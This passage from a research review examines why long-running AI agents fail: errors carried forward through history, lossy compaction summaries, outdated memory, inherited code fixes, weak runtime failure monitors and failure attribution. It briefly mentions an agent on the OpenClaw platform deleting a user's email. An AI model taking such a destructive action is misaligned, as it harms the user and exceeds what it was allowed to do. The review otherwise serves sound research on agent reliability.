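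Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In one game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning helped models compute running sums. However, models could safely ignore their earlier answers in that task, while players in these games have good reason to consider past behaviour.

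Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, and its cooperation rate in the trust game with 80 visible rounds rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent. They selected the training examples by style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

The models were small or old, the players in each match were copies of one model, and three runs are few when results vary this much. A longer history also doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 returned to full cooperation after about 50 rounds when it could see the whole game, but kept defecting when it could see only the last ten rounds. The amount of history they could see did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved. These games are weak evidence about office assistants or coding agents, but they show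 that an agent's choices can depend on how long an old event stays in its history.

### Why the cause is hard to find in a long record

A person investigating the refusal at turn 40 faces a problem similar to the model's, because the user's complaint gives no reason to suspect any one of the six recorded amounts more than the others. The error could also be in the additions or the budget figure.

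In larger tasks, many more earlier results could be the source of a failure. In LongDS-Bench, where cascade errors were the most common kind of long-session error, Xu and colleagues found that each question depends on an average of 2.9 earlier results. If each of those depends on about three more, an investigator who goes back only two levels may have 11 results to check.

Later text also repeats the error as fact. The user's figure of 4,500 appears once, while the extra 900 is included in every total from turn 3 onwards. Breunig gives an example from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Pokémon game. To get past a thirsty guard, the player has to bring lemonade in the 1996 original or tea in the 2004 remake. The model wrongly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours trying to find it. Breunig attributes this to false information that had entered the model's context, though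 the model may also have kept drawing on training data about the remake.

The original evidence may go out of date. Suppose that at turn 30 the supplier had corrected the invoice to 4,700. The record would then contain 4,500, 5,400 and 4,700 as amounts for the same invoice. An investigator would have to compare the assistant's reply at turn 3 with 4,500, which was correct at the time, and use 4,700 to judge the decision at turn 40. Using the latest figure for both would make the original misreading look like an error of 700 instead of 900.

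When a model produces a word, its attention mechanism gives different weights to the earlier words. Li and colleagues, who replaced replies one at a time, found that these attention patterns did not reveal which reply was responsible. One possible reason appears in the budget session. At turn 40, the assistant needs only its last total and the new invoice, so it could produce the wrong refusal while giving almost no weight to turn 3.

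*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) measured how quickly attention weakens over 5 to 100 tokens in four models and found that this rate did not predict how well they retrieved facts. The experiment did not involve tracing failures, but it is another reason to be cautious about using attention to judge what a model can use.

### Why a complete record is still worth keeping

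A shorter history would make the budget error even harder to find. If compaction at turn 30 had reduced the earlier turns to "spent so far: 16,300", neither the assistant nor anyone reading its history could recover the 4,500. With the full history, an investigator can compare the user's six invoices with the six recorded amounts and find the mismatch in a minute or two.

Current models are also good at this kind of search. If the user asked at turn 40 for the amount of the third invoice, a leading model would very probably find the right figure. But the user has no reason to ask about that invoice in particular. A request to check every recorded amount against the original messages would cover it without anyone guessing where the error was.

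A developer can store every message and tool result outside the model's context window, so that an investigator can consult the full record even if the model continues from a shorter version.

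## What goes wrong when history is summarised, stored or left in files?

Summaries, memory records and files can all carry errors forward, but the errors arise in different ways and are not equally easy to reverse.

### How compaction works

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, adapted the compaction procedure of OpenClaw, the platform behind the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. It has four steps:

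1. After every action, the software adds the action and its result to the history and checks the length.
2. If the history exceeds a set limit, the software sends the older part to a language model. The model writes a summary under fixed headings: the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical data.
3. The summary replaces the older part, and the agent continues from it. The system prompt and the most recent turn stay word for word.
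4. At the next compaction, the model updates the summary from the previous summary and the messages since then.

Once messages are summarised, the model no longer sees the originals, so a detail missing from one summary is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the model should preserve everything in the previous summary but may remove anything no longer relevant. It has to judge relevance without knowing what the user will ask next.

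Suppose the user tells the budget assistant at turn 2 to ask before paying any new supplier, and mentions at turn 25 that the 5,300 invoice is only an estimate. Compaction at turn 30 produces this summary: "Budget 20,000. Spent so far 16,300. Next step: approve invoices that fit the budget." The summary omits the instruction and includes the 5,300 in the total without marking it as an estimate. If a new supplier sends an invoice at turn 39, the assistant will approve it without asking, and its history will contain no sign that this is wrong.

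*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, a follow-up by Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a recorded example from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent had to find the total a user had received from coworkers on the payment app Venmo since a certain date. It had found 36 payments totalling 1,676 but had not yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out the restriction to coworkers and contained an instruction to use 1,676 as the answer.

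The researchers restarted the agent three times from the history before compaction, and each time it looked up the coworkers and gave the correct answer, 786. In three restarts from the summary, it answered 1,676 twice and recovered once.

### Runs with and without the new summary

In their first study, Min and colleagues measured the immediate effect of compaction at 590 points in AppWorld runs. At each point, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue from either the context just before compaction or the new summary and the most recent turn. MiniMax-M3 wrote the summaries and acted as the agent. The researchers ran each version three to five times, which gave 4,640 continuations of at most five actions each.

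On the first action after compaction, the apps rejected about one extra action in every nine runs (an average of 0.108 per run). The agent also repeated an average of 0.031 more of its earlier actions per run, and this increase was larger at the second action. Both increases remained above zero for all five actions. The test did not follow the runs to the end, so it did not measure how often compaction made a task fail.

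A related test suggests why the errors began so soon. The researchers sampled the agent's next action 24 times from each of several versions of the history and compared its choices with those it made from the full history. They scored the difference from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no choices in common). It was 0.149 when the old summary was followed by the full text of the newest messages, 0.233 when the model had merged those messages into a new summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. The new summary therefore preserved only about 40 per cent of the newest messages' influence on the agent's next action.

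Agents working from summaries also had trouble recognising that a task was finished. At a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples when it had a summary, 66.6 per cent when it had the full history, and 77.2 per cent when the software had deleted the oldest turns instead of summarising them. At limits of about 4,000 tokens and above, deleting old turns also gave overall success rates at least as good as summarising them. This may be peculiar to AppWorld, where an agent can look up most lost facts again. An agent can't recover an instruction that way if the user gave it only in conversation.

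In the 590-point test, Min and colleagues rebuilt the apps' state by repeating the recorded actions, but they did not measure whether the rebuilt states matched, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. A mismatch would probably add noise rather than favour one version, but that is an assumption.

### The effect on whole tasks

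The follow-up ran the continuations to the end, nine times from each version, with no further compaction. Min and colleagues define the harm done by one compaction as

H = (success rate from the earlier context) − (success rate from the summary).

In the Venmo case, H was 3/3 − 1/3, or 0.67. They also prove that

(average success with compaction) = (average success without it) − (average total of H per run).

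The whole loss can therefore come from one bad summary in a run with several harmless ones.

In AppWorld, 47 of 197 compactions lowered the success rate, 11 of them by more than 50 percentage points. Of the 67 compactions in runs that had originally failed, 20 lowered the success rate, 4 raised it and 43 made no difference. Chance would produce about as many increases as decreases, so it is unlikely to explain this imbalance. The other 27 harmful compactions came from runs that had succeeded anyway. Compaction also lengthened the remaining work in 151 of the 197 cases, usually by five steps or fewer.

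Most compactions did no measurable harm on two other benchmarks either. The success rate stayed the same after 184 of 211 compactions in OfficeBench, whose tasks involve documents, spreadsheets and email, and after 141 of 200 in the retail part of τ²-bench.

The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna over three attempts at each task. The last column shows results with revised instructions for the summary, which Min and colleagues developed by finding harmful compactions in training runs and working out what went wrong.

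| Benchmark and measure | No compaction (%) | OpenClaw's instructions (%) | Revised instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, average success | 84.1 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| AppWorld, solved all three times | 78.6 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| OfficeBench, average success | 82.1 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| OfficeBench, solved all three times | 75.8 | 65.3 | 70.5 |
| τ²-bench retail, average success | 85.8 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
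| τ²-bench retail, solved all three times | 72.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 |

Compaction reduced consistency more than average success, which means many affected tasks were still possible but no longer reliable. The revised AppWorld instructions require the model to keep every restriction exactly and label inferences as tentative. The summaries did not get longer, so much of the loss must have come from what the model wrote rather than from the length limit. In the Venmo case, the new summary described 1,676 as "not yet confirmed to be the coworker-only total", and the agent then succeeded in all three continuations.

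Whether a summary drops something important also depends partly on chance. Min and colleagues took seven compactions that had lowered the success rate and had the same model summarise each history again with OpenClaw's instructions. In three of the seven, the original defect did not recur. A developer who sees instructions survive one test of a long session therefore can't assume that they will survive the next.

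The wording around a summary may matter too. Hermes Agent, another open-source platform, adds a notice to each summary that the agent should treat it as background, not as active instructions. The notice is meant to stop the agent from redoing finished work, but it might also lead the agent to disregard a standing instruction that survives only in the summary. In the first study, MiniMax-M3 completed 65.2 per cent of AppWorld tasks with Hermes's method, 71.4 per cent with OpenClaw's and 85.7 per cent without compaction. The two methods differ in several ways, so the notice may not be the reason for Hermes's lower score.

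These figures don't measure the risk in an ordinary long session, because the researchers set context limits of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens to force two or three compactions per task. Leading models now accept about a million tokens. An agent with a large window will compact less often, but each summary will cover far more material.

### Outdated facts in persistent memory

A memory record can be correct when the agent saves it and become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a program that chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tools worked. The remembered choices stay correct for a while, then the right tool changes without warning. The table gives the success rate after the change, in the simulation and in a version that ran real tools on real files.

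| Type of memory | Simulation (%) | Real files (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Last write wins: replaces an entry after a new success | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Revocable: withdraws an entry that recent results contradict | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the program kept following the old entry. Replacing entries did not help in this test, because a new entry required a success with the new tool, and the old entry kept directing the program to the old tool. The revocable memory could withdraw an entry after as few as three results if the recent success rate fell below 34 per cent, and it archived the withdrawn entry for later inspection. Most of its remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before enough evidence had built up.

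Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. If the agent retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and then follows it with probability η, the entry adds at least ξη to the error rate. Memory is worse than none when ξη is greater than the benefit from entries that are still correct. For example, if the agent retrieves the outdated entry 80 per cent of the time and follows it in 90 per cent of those cases, the entry adds at least 72 percentage points to the error rate.

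The programs in these tests followed fixed rules, whereas a language model might detect a doubtful entry. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed, it scored 58.3 per cent with append-only memory and 89.0 per cent with either simple replacement or revocable memory. Simple replacement was therefore enough when the new fact was stated outright. The revocable method also depends on recognising that two entries concern the same subject, and it scored only 4 per cent on questions that required combining several facts.

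Replacing old entries creates a different risk, since the new entry may be wrong. *MoM (2026)* tested this in 140 cases. In each, the memory received a mistaken update, then a message saying that the new value was wrong without repeating the old one. Memories that accepted the update but kept the previous value recovered it every time, while those that deleted it never did. The existing system Graphiti kept the old value marked as invalid but also never recovered it, because it had no operation to reactivate it.

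### Corrections that miss the copies

Correcting a record also requires correcting everything derived from it. Suppose the budget assistant saves a note that spending is 19,800, and later uses it to write a monthly report and a rule to refuse invoices above 200. If the user corrects the note to 18,900, the report and the rule will still be wrong.

Ding and colleagues found that when a memory system updates a fact, it seldom re-examines the summaries, learned procedures or commitments based on the old value. Some systems gradually give unused records less weight, but the right query can still retrieve them. Others let a user delete a record but leave copies in summaries and search indexes.

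Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 200 with writing it, but only 127 deal with updating it, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back its effects. These counts of research papers suggest that researchers have paid much less attention to correcting stored state than to writing it, but they don't measure how often products fail.

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory (2026)* tested whether an old answer persists after a verified correction, using 190 questions and four memory systems. A method that uses each record's origin raised Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 8.2 to 18.2 percentage points. Gains this large suggest that the standard systems handled corrections poorly, but they don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from surviving copies of the old answer.

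### Bug fixes built on earlier fixes

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's earlier edits affect its later work. They arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which later fixes touched some of the same code as earlier ones.

In the clean condition, the researchers applied the real developers' fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on each new one. In the inherited condition, the agent worked on the code as its own earlier fixes had left it. In both conditions, the agent started a fresh conversation for each bug. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs in the clean condition and 36.5 per cent in the inherited one.

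The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed at each position in the chain for four of the models.

| Model | Code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | clean | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| | inherited | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | clean | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| | inherited | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | clean | 60.1 | 63.9 | 66.3 |
| | inherited | 59.8 | 36.1 | 19.6 |
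| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | clean | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| | inherited | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |

The later bugs were slightly easier than the earlier ones when the code was clean, so harder tasks can't explain the decline. On the first bug, before the agent had changed anything, results were nearly the same in both conditions.

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs in the inherited condition. In 318 cases (48 per cent), the same model had fixed the bug in clean code. Chance may explain some of these cases, because a model that fixes a bug only half the time will often succeed in one condition and fail in the other.

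In the cases the researchers could trace to a single shared file, an earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In the MONAI project, for example, the developers' fix for one bug covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. The agent later made the correct change for another bug, but a test that relied on the missing edits still failed. In the amaranth project, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to its task. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

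Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that the earlier bug reports didn't mention, so an agent could do exactly what the first report asked and still leave the code unready for the third. The 22-point drop therefore includes both real errors and reasonable fixes that differed from the developers' own.

Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next raised the average only from 36.5 to 36.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2 to 46.8 per cent. The drop from clean to inherited code was 40 per cent when the software summarised conversations longer than 50,000 tokens, and 33 per cent when it kept the full text. Summarising had done no harm on clean code, so the lost details may have mattered more when the agent also had to deal with its own earlier changes.

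Agents also struggled in *SWE-Chain (2026)*, where they upgraded software packages through a series of releases, building on their own earlier changes. Nine leading configurations completed an average of 44.8 per cent of the work. There was no comparison with agents that started each upgrade from clean code, so the result can't show how much the inherited code contributed to the failures.

### Which errors are easiest to inspect and reverse

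A bad summary is usually the easiest of these errors to find and undo if the developer has kept the full history. The summary is a single text, so an investigator can compare it line by line with the messages it replaced. The developer can then write a new summary or return to the original messages. If the software discarded the history, neither fix is possible. Developers also can't check an encrypted summary, such as OpenAI's, by reading it.

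Memory records are often just as readable, but an investigator has to find every copy and everything the agent derived from them. Reversing a bad update also requires the old value and some way to restore it, as the Graphiti result shows. If each record includes its source, the investigator can check the budget note of 19,800 against the invoices behind it.

Changes to the environment include some that are the easiest to reverse and others that can't be reversed. Programmers normally keep code under version control, which records every edit and can restore any earlier version exactly. But this record doesn't show the edits an agent should have made and didn't, which were the more common problem in ChainSWE. Undoing an early fix can also break later work that depends on it. Outside version control, an agent may not be able to recover a deleted email or take back a payment. Ding and colleagues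 consider external effects like these the hardest to roll back, and found even less work on them than on restoring an agent's internal records.

Correcting an error only in the history can also make agents perform worse, as happened in the grid-filling test when researchers rewrote a wrong entry in the history but left the same error in the grid.

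## Can a failing session be recognised while it is still running?

Restoring a summary or undoing an edit helps only if someone notices that the session has gone wrong. While the budget session is running, the operator has no list of correct totals to compare with the assistant's replies. The replies don't look suspicious either. If the operator asked for the total five times at turn 25, the assistant would probably give 16,300 each time.

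A monitor therefore has to use signals that don't require knowing the right answer, such as how much repeated answers differ or how confident the model is. Şenol tested several of these, first in short tasks and then over 100 turns.

### Short tasks with and without the assistant's replies

The short test used 48 of Laban and Hayashi's arithmetic problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. Three models answered every turn twice, once from the full history and once from the user's messages alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the last turn.

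| Model | Full history | User's messages alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 | 35.4 |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large to be. Mistral 7B tended to keep asking for more information after the user had supplied everything when its context included its own replies.

Şenol measured three signals before the last turn: consistency (how often repeated samples gave the same answer), stability (how similar their reasoning was in wording and meaning), and coherence (how rarely consecutive reasoning steps contradicted each other). None of them predicted which problems the model would fail. All the correlations were within 0.05 of zero, but consistency could be measured on only 29 problems, so a weak link is still possible.

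### A hundred turns at the same difficulty

Şenol built CDR-Stream to rule out harder questions as the reason for a late decline. It is a set of 100-turn sessions in which the assistant tracks a budget, stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each turn contains new events and a question, and a program calculates the right answer. The questions have 12 levels of difficulty, and Şenol chose the levels for each model based on its accuracy on single questions. The difficulty stayed the same in some sessions and changed at set turns in others.

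GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 sessions. With the full history, their accuracy was about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 and about 0.1 after turn 20. It fell similarly in sessions where the questions stayed easy, to between 0.10 and 0.14 from turn 21 on.

Şenol then replaced the full history with a correct summary of the current state and the newest message. Accuracy in the later part of the easy sessions was between 0.82 and 0.86, and accuracy over all sessions was 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the full history. This replacement shortened the text, removed the earlier replies and supplied the right state at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

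All three models are small or old, so the size of the collapse may not apply to current ones. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate even on the hardest questions to fit the test's difficulty range. But Şenol tested it only on single questions, so the study doesn't show how it would perform over 100 turns.

The warning signals barely reacted to the collapse. Şenol had complete figures for all of them only with GPT-4o-mini, working from the full history.

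| Measure | Start of session | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, as the model lost track of the state, its accuracy halved while its replies became more consistent. Consistency fell mostly after accuracy had already dropped, so a monitor that triggers when consistency falls would have missed the failure.

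Şenol also applied five drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a stream of numbers departs from its normal level. One of them, CUSUM, adds up shortfalls from the expected level and goes off when the sum passes a limit. None of the signals qualified as an early warning. To qualify, a signal had to set off its detector before a detector tracking the true accuracy went off, rarely cause false alarms, and do both across the models.

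With the full history, accuracy fell from the first turns, so the detectors had no normal level to learn from. With the correct summaries, they only had to find the planned changes in difficulty. A rule based on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 sessions with such changes for Llama 3 70B and 16 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. It also flagged sessions in which the difficulty never changed, 6 of 12 for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma.

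The monitor did poorly partly because it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and the first planned change came at turn 34. When Şenol later removed this delay, coherence gave fewer false alarms, but it caught only 5 to 8 of the 18 changing sessions for each model, usually later than the detector that used the true accuracy.

### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Even a monitor with access to the correct answers would have trouble detecting failure in a single session. Suppose it measures the share of correct answers over the last W turns of m sessions, or n = mW answers. Accuracy starts at p₀, then drops by δ to p₁. If the answers are independent, the measured share varies by chance around the true accuracy p with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ = √(p(1 − p)).

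To limit the chance of a false alarm to α, the monitor must go off only when the share falls below

k = p₀ − z₁₋ασ₀/√n,

where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. After the drop, the share varies around p₁. It falls below k with probability β or more only if k is at least z_βσ₁/√n above p₁. Putting the two conditions together gives Şenol's bound:

δ ≥ (z₁₋ασ₀ + z_βσ₁) / √(mW)

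With a baseline accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20 turns and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, σ₀ is 0.4 and z₁₋α is 1.645, so the alarm threshold is 0.8 − 1.645 × 0.4/√20, or about 0.65. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, meaning that the share falls below this threshold, the true accuracy has to be about 0.56. The smallest detectable drop is therefore about 0.24.

That applies to a single check. A monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100 has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so each check needs a stricter threshold. The last column of the table comes from Şenol's simulations of real detectors, which had to find the drop within 33 turns.

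| Sessions pooled | Bound, one check | Bound, 67 checks | Drop needed in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The planned changes in CDR-Stream lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so most were too small to detect in one session. The initial collapse was large enough to detect, but it ended before a 20-turn window could fill.

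Pooling sessions helps an operator because chance variations partly cancel out. If a company changes its compaction instructions and every session gets slightly worse, 18 sessions together can reveal the decline. The operator can also have staff check a sample of answers to find out which are right.

An individual user gains little from pooling, because a pooled alarm doesn't identify which session failed and may not go off at all if only one did. If accuracy drops by 0.5 in one of 18 sessions, the average drops by less than 0.03, which is below even the most favourable bound in the table. The budget assistant made one mistake that no other session shared, so pooling would not have found it.

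### Entropy and stated confidence

Şenol did not test token entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about each word it writes. Before each token, the model assigns a probability P(v) to every possible token v, and the entropy is

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v).

The entropy, H, is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) averaged the entropy over each reply and reset the conversation when the average rose sharply from one reply to the next. With Llama 3.1 8B, these resets helped more than resets at random or fixed intervals, so the rises probably carried some information about when the model was in trouble. But on one of the three tasks, the entropy method made more than twice as many resets as the fixed schedule (96 against 44). The researchers did not measure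 how many of the resets were justified.

A monitor can measure semantic entropy by sampling several whole answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy over the groups. This catches a model whose answers vary in meaning, but not one that is consistently wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. The semantic entropy was 1.01, below the alarm threshold of 1.1, and the agent in charge based its final answer on the false claim.

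Researchers usually score a warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Depending on the model and the type of task, token entropy scored from 0.47 to 0.65 and semantic entropy from 0.53 to 0.69.

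Their own signal did better, scoring from 0.67 to 0.81. It combines the model's uncertainty about its words with signs of trouble in the conversation, such as an agent repeating itself or getting a tool result that doesn't match its request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised an alarm in the first fifth of 68 per cent of failed airline conversations and 97 per cent of failed retail ones. These figures cover only failed conversations, so they don't measure how often the signal raised false alarms.

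*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less hopeful result for five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on long research tasks. Halfway through a run, no signal predicted success with an average AUROC above 0.60. The models' stated confidence at that point averaged 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded. By the end of the run, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85. Semantic entropy could not be used during a run because it needed eight finished attempts at the same task.

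Li and colleagues think the early signals were weak because the agents kept changing direction. In 87 per cent of runs on one benchmark, the agent dropped one line of search for another, so its confidence in the first had little to do with the final answer. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents change direction less often, stated confidence at the halfway point scored between 0.66 and 0.78 in three models.

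A model's confidence can also rise just because a conversation gets longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a city from a series of clues, then replaced a clue with an exchange that contained no information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability the model gave to its answer being true rose from 74 to 85 per cent. Asking instead whether the clues were sufficient to settle the answer worked better, and in Llama 3.1 70B that score fell from 14 to 3 per cent after the uninformative exchange.

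Pressure from a user can also mislead such a monitor. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama 3.1 8B to reconsider its answers. The model's confidence sometimes rose, and in 23.7 per cent of those cases it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor may have a high AUROC only because it recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without examining any individual run. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives them all the same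 prediction.

In a comparison of failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model, across several large collections of recorded runs, monitors scored close to chance early in a run, between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictors that read the model's internal activity averaged 0.51. One of the monitors came from *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026). On one collection, that monitor did little better than chance through the first 30 steps, even when the comparison included different tasks.

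The signal got somewhat stronger as runs went on, with the score rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in a collection of Llama 3 runs. It was weaker in more capable models. Among 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. This makes the signal less promising for monitoring current agents, although the models differed in more than ability.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget to find how good a monitor must be for stopping doubtful runs to help. In their main test, the monitor needed a score of 0.84 to 0.93, because a weaker one stops too many runs that would have succeeded. An operator who only wants to ask the user a question when the monitor raises an alarm, rather than stop the run, could accept more false alarms.

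Tayebati et al. and Li et al. both compared runs on different tasks, so their better scores may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The user of the budget assistant needs to know whether this total is wrong, so a warning that budget tracking is hard would be no use.

### The same question with a clean history

A more direct check is to ask the question again without the assistant's earlier replies and compare the two answers. At turn 3, the budget assistant's total is 8,400. A second copy of the model, given only the user's three invoices, would probably answer 7,500, and the mismatch would appear 37 turns before the wrong refusal.

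*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether false claims in a conversation still affect a model after an attempted reset. It measures how likely the model is to choose a particular wrong answer with and without the earlier conversation. If the earlier conversation still makes that answer more likely, the reset hasn't worked.

When the two answers disagree, Şenol's short test suggests trusting the one from the version without the assistant's replies. In 39 cases, exactly one version solved the problem, and in 34 of them it was that one. But Şenol did not test whether comparing the answers works as an alarm. The closest measure recorded whether the version without the replies was ready to answer while the other was still asking for information. It detected failures that had already begun and did not predict them.

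A model reviewing a session should not see the assistant's earlier replies while it works out what the user wanted. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a reviewer that inferred this from the user's messages alone, then checked the assistant's work against it. GPT-5-mini solved 80 per cent of a small set of arithmetic problems with this review and 60 per cent without it. When the reviewer could also see the assistant's replies while inferring what the user wanted, the figure fell to 40 per cent. Telling the reviewer to ignore those replies did not close the gap.

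However, the reviewer reported a problem in 94 to 99 per cent of the turns it examined on the split-up tasks. Many of those conversations really were failing, because the researchers had chosen difficult cases, but an operator couldn't act on an alarm that goes off almost every time.

A clean-history check also requires an extra answer each time, and it gets harder as the session grows. By turn 90 of a CDR-Stream session, the second copy would have to work out the whole state from 90 messages, and Şenol did not measure how well models do that. If the second copy often failed, most of the mismatches would be false alarms.

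The check also can't leave out everything the assistant produced if some of the facts came from tools. When the reviewing model's developers removed all the assistant's messages from τ²-bench telephone-support tasks, including the tool results, every completed run failed. Keeping the tool results avoids this but can reintroduce the error. For example, if the budget assistant had entered 5,400 in the company's accounts and the second copy read the amount from there, the two totals would agree despite the error.

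## Can the cause be found by reading the record?

The operator learns from the user's objection at turn 40 that the budget session has failed, but not which step caused the failure. Failure attribution means finding that step in the finished record, or trajectory. When several agents work together, it also means finding the agent responsible. In most studies of failure attribution, researchers give the record to a language model, called a judge, and ask it to name one step.

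### The decisive step

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write out the definition that most of this research uses. Let τ be a run with steps 1 to T, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take a failed run, keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the agent continue from there. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction leads to success:

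t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

In the budget session, t* is turn 3. Adding up the invoices again at a later turn would also have prevented the failure, but t* is defined as the earliest such step.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, add the condition that the step itself must be an error. Without this condition, turn 1 could count as the cause even though it contains no mistake, because the failure would have been prevented if the assistant had promised then to recheck every figure before refusing anything.

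### Cases with no clear answer

The definition works well when a single mistake causes the failure. Suppose the assistant had recorded two invoices, one at turn 3 and one at turn 12, each 300 too high. Its total at turn 40 would be 19,500, and it would wrongly refuse the 700 invoice. Correcting either entry would lower the total to 19,200, and the invoice would fit. The two errors contribute equally, but only the one at turn 3 meets the definition.

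Now suppose that the assistant makes the original mistake at turn 3 and also misreads the 700 at turn 40 as 1,700. If someone corrects only turn 3, the assistant adds 1,700 to 18,900 and refuses. If someone corrects only the misreading at turn 40, it adds 700 to 19,800 and still refuses. Neither correction is enough alone. For such cases, *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive step set, the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome. Here that would be turns 3 and 40, but the answer depends on what counts as a correction. If a correction can replace the whole reply at turn 40 with an approval, turn 40 is enough by itself, and replacing the last step would also fix almost any other run that ends in a wrong answer.

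There is a deeper disagreement about errors that the agent could still have corrected. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines the "decisive step" as the action that makes the goal unreachable. In the budget session, no action before turn 40 does that, because the assistant could still recount. This definition therefore places the decisive step at turn 40 or later, while the other places it at turn 3. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of failed command-line runs by labelling the decisive error and the point of no recovery separately.

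Some failures don't happen at any particular step. Suppose the user asks at turn 2 for a list of approved invoices to go to the accountant before the session ends, and the agent never sends it, though it could have done so at any later turn. Naagarajan and Streif call this an omission, and by their definition it has no decisive step. Every failure in their test set needs a label, so by convention they use the step where the agent gave up, which is either its handoff to a human or its last tool call.

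### Who&When and its three strategies

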